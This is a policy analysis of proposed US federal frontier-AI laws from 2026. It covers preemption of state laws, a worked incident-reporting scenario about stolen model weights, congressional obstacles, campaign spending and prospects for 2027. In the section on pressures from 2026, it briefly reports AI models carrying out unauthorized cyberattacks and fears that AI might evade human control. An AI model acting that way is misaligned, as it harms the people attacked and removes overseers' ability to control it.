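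California's AB 2013 shows how much the sponsors narrowed the clause. The law makes developers post a summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system, including whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The June draft would almost certainly have suspended it as a rule about development. The July text would block a rule about disclosing training only if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. Copyright doesn't, so AB 2013 would survive. Texas's ban on building systems to produce child abuse material would also survive, because it doesn't concern disclosure, audits or incident reports.

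State chatbot laws would be even safer from preemption. Those that protect children have their own exception. A law requiring chatbots to tell adults they are talking to a machine would need no exception, because it falls outside the three preempted subjects. This would be true even if the law put obligations on developers. The exception for deployers doesn't cover such laws, but that condition only limits the exception and doesn't create a separate ban.

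### Stolen weights in New York

Suppose Alder is based in Manhattan and Congress enacts one of the federal proposals on July 1, 2027. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, Alder's security team concludes that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model. Nobody has been hurt, and Alder has no evidence that anyone is about to be.

| | Who must be told | Deadline | Maximum fine if Alder is 30 days late |
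|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Nobody under the RAISE Act, unless the theft leads to death or injury | None yet | None |
| June draft | CAISI | March 21 | $30 million |
| July FRONTIER Act | Under secretary, with access for opted-in attorneys general | 9 a.m. on March 9 | $30 million |
| Trahan's revision | Federal AI security office | 9 a.m. on March 9, or earlier if Alder should have noticed sooner | $30 million |
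| SAFE AI Act | Nobody yet, if reporting starts after 18 months | None until 2029 | None |

The row for the June draft assumes that the draft's reporting duty has begun, and the row for Trahan's revision assumes that she keeps the July bill's deadline and fines.

Both the June draft and the July bill count a theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt. For this kind of event, New Yorkers would be better off under the July bill than under their own law.

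Suppose that a gang uses the stolen model in April to attack a hospital, and a patient is injured. If Congress has done nothing, Alder must tell New York's office within 72 hours of having reason to believe that the theft led to the injury. A late report could cost it up to $1 million for a first violation, and possibly more if a court counted each day as a separate violation. The same would be true under the SAFE AI Act until that act's own reporting duty began. Under Trahan's revision, Alder would have to file both this report and the federal one. Under the July bill, it would not have to report to New York if the sponsors are right about how the bill affects existing laws, but the state's attorney general could opt in and then sue over a late federal report.

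The date of the theft matters as much as the choice of bill. If Alder had discovered it on October 4, 2027, the FRONTIER Act's reporting channel might not yet have existed. If the patient had also been injured that month, New York's rule, which would have applied the previous June, would no longer have applied. There might then have been no frontier law requiring Alder to tell any regulator, unless the danger to life was imminent.

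### The case for one standard

Obernolte told Ripon Advance that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road." In an opinion article that DLA Piper quotes, he and Trahan argued that AI policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it. Preemption was one condition of Republican support, and Trahan got audits, licensed verifiers and federal rulemaking in return.

A single standard is most useful for incident reports. In the first days after a serious theft, Alder's best security people should be looking for the intruder, but under the state laws they might also have to help prepare separate reports for New York, Illinois and California. A federal office with access to intelligence could also warn other laboratories about the same attackers, which would be much harder for a state office. But Congress could get most of this benefit by letting states continue to require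 reports and making them accept a copy of the federal one.

The argument is weaker for frameworks, because a company can already publish one document that satisfies the strictest state.

Once all its duties were in force, the July bill would require more of the largest developers than the RAISE Act does, including yearly audits and minimum requirements for frameworks. If the sponsors delayed preemption until the federal duties began, limited it to companies that owe those duties and gave it an expiry date, New York would be trading its law for a stronger one. The largest developers would lose little from those changes, since they would still end up with one set of rules on the three subjects.

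## Why no bill has passed, and what the next Congress changes

The Center Square reported that no federal AI framework had made it out of committee in either chamber by the summer of 2026, and none appears to have done so since. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors but has never come to a vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a narrower bill on chatbots, and the House Science Committee unanimously approved one on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Given this bipartisan support, hostility between the parties can't be the whole reason no framework has passed.

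### Votes lost over preemption

Every bill on frontier models has to address state laws, and every approach so far has lost votes. Cruz, Scalise and the White House want a national rule that replaces state rules, but seventeen Republican governors opposed the 2025 moratorium, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Democrats also disagree with each other. Peters welcomed the July bill because it would end a patchwork of state laws, while Trahan accepted preemption in June, narrowed it in July and dropped it in November. Obernolte has not signed on to her latest version.

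The House passed its children's online safety package by leaving out preemption of state AI laws. Sponsors of a frontier AI bill could try the same approach, but it would leave the RAISE Act and similar state laws intact unless a court found a conflict with the federal law. Many Republicans would see that as a defeat on preemption.

### House Democrats' refusal in June

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described the June draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it. Their demands were incompatible, since industry disliked the audits and consumer advocates wanted to keep state protections. When the sponsors cut the draft down in July, they dropped the workforce title, the part most relevant to unions.

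House Democratic leaders also had little reason to give up state laws in June, because they expected to win a majority in November. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party torn between compromise and sweeping regulation. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who sits on the House Democrats' AI commission, agreed with Trahan that the matter was urgent but said a bill needed real agreement from members and outside groups. He told reporters that the commission would have a framework ready by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control next year," according to the Miami Herald.

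### Too many committees

Trahan and Obernolte also lacked the support of the Republican leadership. Scalise said he would look to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, for AI legislation, the Miami Herald reported. The FRONTIER Act later went to that committee and to the Science Committee, and neither has voted on it.

Most of the bills that moved fell within a single committee's jurisdiction. House Science handled the CAISI bill and Senate Commerce handled the CHATBOT Act, so one willing chair could schedule a vote on each. A full frontier bill involves commerce, national security, the Energy Department's laboratories and the courts. Each committee that claims a part can delay the rest of the bill, and in late November the *New York Times* reported that this was happening to the bipartisan effort.

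In September, Hawley and Blumenthal tried to bypass the committee chairs by pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI testing bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill had sat for a year in the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, was negotiating a different bill with Thune, the majority leader. Leaders can bring a bill to the floor without the committee's approval, but Thune would have had to set aside his own talks with Cruz to do it.

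### Sixty votes and a signature

Republicans hold 53 seats in the current Senate, so they need at least seven Democrats to end debate. Democrats could therefore block any bill that only displaced state laws, which is why Cruz tried to pass the moratorium through the budget process. But Democrats could not bring a bill to the floor unless Republican leaders agreed.

Any bill that passed Congress would have gone to a president who said in September that existing powers were adequate. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, predicted stiff opposition from the administration and its "hands-off policy". The policy has not been especially hands-off, since in June officials withdrew Anthropic's best models from the market for 18 days and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release. Trump may dislike a frontier law partly because it would restrict the government.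 Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, he would have to follow a set procedure, with hearings and court review, to hold back a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, whereas he now gets much the same result with a letter or a phone call.

### The defense bill and the last weeks

In September, Gold's sources thought the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were the only viable way to get an AI safety law before 2027. The senators never introduced their bill, which left the annual defense bill as the obvious bill to attach such a law to.

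The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. The subjects of its nine divisions include the military, the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. One of its research provisions sets up a Pentagon pilot program on automated data security for AI systems.

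The bill also includes three acts on chip exports: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. In *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, Techkoll expected Congress to adopt them within days. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had just acknowledged to senators that smugglers had taken the company's chips to China. These acts regulate hardware sales, so they would not require developers to publish a framework or report incidents. Coverage of the deal mentions no duties for frontier developers and no preemption of state AI laws. Early reports on very long bills often miss things, however, so the division called "Other Matters" could still contain such provisions.

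The chip measures show that Congress can still act on AI in December when both parties agree and the text is ready, but the frontier proposals met neither condition.

### What raised the pressure in 2026

The July break-ins did more than any think tank report to put frontier safety on the agenda. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) began its account of why Democrats want to act with unauthorized cyberattacks by AI models and the fear that AI might evade human control altogether. Representative Houchin, a Republican, had cited the OpenAI incident when she introduced the FRONTIER Act.

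Employees of AI companies added to the pressure. On July 28, more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senator Bernie Sanders then arranged a closed briefing for lawmakers of both parties on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, where the speakers included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

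Two days after the midterms, the evaluation group METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) described panic among safety researchers and noted that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore had to trust METR's judgment, which is a fair argument for giving a regulator legal access to such evidence.

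It is harder to tell how far voters share these worries. *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute (Gage, 2026), cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of respondents said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victory partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

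Hashim is probably closer to right. The poll question combined AI with data centers, which voters blame for higher electricity bills, and people can call an issue a major factor without changing their vote. Local measures are firmer evidence, and 40 of the 41 on data centers went against the industry. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) found that candidates campaigned on jobs, utility bills and children's chatbots. The FRONTIER Act is not about any of these. Democrats have a clear mandate to do something about AI, but a much weaker one for audits of catastrophic risk.

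### What the companies want

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the most detailed company plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

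This goes well beyond the July FRONTIER Act, which would let officials stop training only in an emergency and would not have them work inside laboratories. It is closer to the SAFE AI Act.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term refers to an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The charge has some merit where compliance costs are the same for large and small companies. If assessments and resident evaluators cost $10 million a year, Alder, the invented maker of a popular chatbot, would spend less than 0.1 percent of its average revenue on them, while an invented rival, Birch, with annual revenue of $100 million, would spend 10 percent.

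The waiting period, however, slows the leading developer most. If Alder's new model could cut the time needed to build its successor from twelve months to eight, a 90-day wait would use up three of the four months saved, while a rival with a weaker model would face no delay. Chinese developers wouldn't have to wait either, which is a better objection to the plan than regulatory capture.

OpenAI's position has shifted and is harder to determine. The company opposed California's SB 53 but later asked the state to strengthen it, and it accepted government vetting of GPT-5.6 while objecting to the practice. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei's September call for slower development, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also fighting state AI laws in court. Executives can sincerely want everyone to slow down while resisting rules that would slow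 only their own company, so their general statements of support are weak evidence of how their lobbyists will treat a particular clause.

### Campaign money

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants a single federal law to preempt state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Gage. Like Sacks, the network argues that regulation protects incumbents and helps China. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

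AI-focused committees spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections through November 6. By Gage's count, groups aligned with the industry spent $27.9 million of this, and groups concerned with safety or hostile to the large companies spent $44.4 million, about 60 percent more.

The industry's election spending achieved little. Hashim points out that Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered. Two groups on the other side, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed eleven candidates between them, and all eleven lost. But the election was a landslide, and some of those candidates might have lost anyway. The effect on legislators may matter more than the effect on voters, because members now have less reason to fear heavy hostile advertising if they support an AI bill.

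That fear could return. The three gifts to Leading the Future total $75 million, far more than its side of the debate spent on these races. Some of the difference may have gone to overhead or other activities, but the donors can afford to spend again in 2028.

### January 2027

Democrats take over both chambers when the new Congress convenes on January 3. WilmerHale counted 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, with ten undecided. In the Senate, it counted 55 for Democrats and 44 for Republicans, with one undecided. The firm expects AI to top the agenda. Democrats plan a "flood" of bills on AI systems and data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

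The most immediate change is control of the schedule. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, can bring an AI bill to the House floor and pass it without Republican votes even if 38 Democrats oppose it. In the Senate, a Democratic leader replaces Thune, and Cruz loses the Commerce chair. The senior member of the majority party usually becomes chair, so Maria Cantwell would take over Commerce, Frank Pallone would lead House Energy and Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren would lead House Science. The party does not appear to have confirmed these choices. Cantwell's promotion would matter a great deal because she has her own rival framework for catastrophic risks.

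It is clearer who will chair the main investigative committees. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) names Robert Garcia for House Oversight and says Jamie Raskin is in line for House Judiciary. Garcia's whole statement on election night was "Lawyer up." Committees can send letters now, but the firm expects subpoenas only after the committees organize and adopt their rules early in 2027.

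Investigations don't need Trump's signature, so they may produce results before any bill does. WilmerHale expects questions about how developers test models before release and monitor them afterward. It also expects scrutiny of CAISI, which it says the government has renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A committee could demand the unpublished White House testing framework, the letter that took Anthropic's models off the market and the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

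A subpoena is still a poor substitute for a disclosure law. It covers only what a committee thinks to ask for, and enforcing it against a company that refuses can take months. Committees may also have little time for safety frameworks because they have other things to investigate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that on November 23 Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

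WilmerHale advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. For example, a company that has promised independent audits but hasn't hired an auditor may have to explain why to a congressional committee.

### A select committee on AI

On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the candidates for majority leader, to propose a Select Committee on AI with enough "power and resources" to keep up with the technology (Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026)). He also wanted the next leader to have a plan on the first day, including outside evaluation of models and perhaps a ban on recursive self-improvement. Hickenlooper has compared the regulation he wants to the rules for nuclear weapons and airplanes (Gioino (2026)).

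Two other Democrats had made similar proposals in September. Ruben Gallego asked Thune and Schumer for a bipartisan committee from the start of the next Congress (Office of Senator Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). House Democrats have been preparing their own select committee with subpoena power, according to IAPP.

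Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were still debating the best way to move quickly. The main problem with a select committee is that it would be slow to start. It needs members, staff and rules before it can do anything, and senators can filibuster the resolution that creates it. The existing committees will still have to write the bills unless the new one can send its own to the floor, in which case their chairs will resist losing the work. Senator Hickenlooper says the new committee would complement the existing ones, which suggests that it couldn't send bills to the floor.

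The House tried something similar on climate change. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on energy and global warming. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected strongly, and the new panel got no power to write legislation. It held many hearings, but the climate bill that passed the House in 2009 and then died in the Senate came out of Energy and Commerce.

A select committee on AI could be useful for investigations, since no existing committee can easily examine a model's training, the export controls that apply to it and a cyberattack involving it. Hickenlooper's letter may make it harder to recruit Republicans, because he also recommends the committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust." An agreement among the existing committee chairs on who handles each title of a bill would probably produce legislation faster than a select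 committee would.

### Paths to a law in 2027

The table assumes that Democrats finish with 256 House seats and 55 or 56 in the Senate, and that everyone votes.

| Path | Likely content | Votes needed beyond the Democrats | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | Trahan's revision or the SAFE AI Act, with state laws intact | 4 or 5 Republican senators, and Trump's signature | Republicans get no preemption |
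| Trade | Stronger federal duties in return for displacing matching state laws | 4 or 5 Republican senators, plus one for each Democrat who refuses; Trump's signature | Consumer groups, state officials and many Democrats |
| Narrow bill | Chatbots, incident reporting or CAISI's legal status | 4 or 5 Republican senators, and Trump's signature | Differences between the chambers; constitutional challenges to chatbot rules |
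| Override of a veto | Any of these | 34 Republican representatives and 11 or 12 Republican senators | Party loyalty |
| No law | State laws, investigations and informal federal holds | None | None |

**A federal floor** suits most Democrats best, and the House could pass one alone. Four Republican senators have already joined AI bills or talks: Hawley, Curtis, Cruz and Thune. Hawley has sponsored mandatory testing and might vote for a floor. Curtis has worked mainly on chatbots. Cruz and Thune wanted their own bill to displace state laws, which a floor would not do. The sponsors would need votes from several Republicans who now say little about frontier AI. Democrats could abolish the filibuster and pass the bill by themselves, but Trump could veto a party-line bill.

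**Trading preemption for stronger duties** would give Cruz, Obernolte and the companies a reason to take part. Bullock's one-to-one preemption is a sensible basis for the trade if each state duty lapses only when its federal replacement starts. Democrats can concede only so much before they lose votes from their own party. If ten of the 56 Democratic senators rejected the deal, the sponsors would need fourteen Republicans instead of four to reach 60 votes. Trahan's change of position in November suggests that House Democrats now see less need to accept preemption, although they still need someone to persuade Trump.

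**Narrow bills** have the best record so far. The chatbot bills already have sponsors in both parties, and parents are more receptive to them than to verification licenses. However, courts could strike them down. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) called the CHATBOT Act an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive First Amendment challenges, which have defeated many state laws on children's online safety. A bill that only required incident reports would also be narrow. It would need no new evaluators and would cover the kind of failure that SB 53 missed.

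Irwin and colleagues describe a group of Democrats who want to start with "low hanging fruit," such as making California's and New York's disclosure rules national. Progressives want data center moratoriums and worker protections, and others want independent audits. "There is no plan," one party insider told them. A simple bill might unite these groups, or the progressives might reject it as too modest a result for a landslide victory.

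A veto would probably stand. An override would need votes from 29 House Republicans even if Democrats held 261 seats, Hashim's higher estimate. Democrats might send Trump a popular bill anyway, so that voters would remember the veto in 2028.

Hashim made the boldest published forecast the morning after the election, predicting that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027. The bill would set demanding safety standards, override less state law and require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for testing and approval. He thought Trump might sign it, because the defeat could turn him against the advisers who had given him bad guidance and the companies would oppose it less. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, more cautiously expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though they might bring a federal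 standard.

Hashim is right that a strong law has become much more likely, but his timing looks optimistic. Three rival texts are circulating, the committees must organize first, and a month after the election a Trump adviser was still attacking Amodei's plan. Congress seems considerably more likely to pass a chatbot or incident-reporting law during 2027 than a licensing regime by spring.

Democrats have a reason to hurry. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that they can't wait until 2028 to deliver what voters asked for. Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would start 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed it after early May 2027, those duties would begin after the November 2028 election, and its sponsors would be campaigning on a law that had barely affected companies.

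If Congress passes nothing, companies will still face more rules than they do today. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, Illinois's audit requirement follows a year later, and the elections gave Democrats a majority of governorships. Officials will also keep their informal power over releases. Each new state law would make a single national standard more valuable to developers, who might then accept duties in 2028 that they would have fought in 2026.
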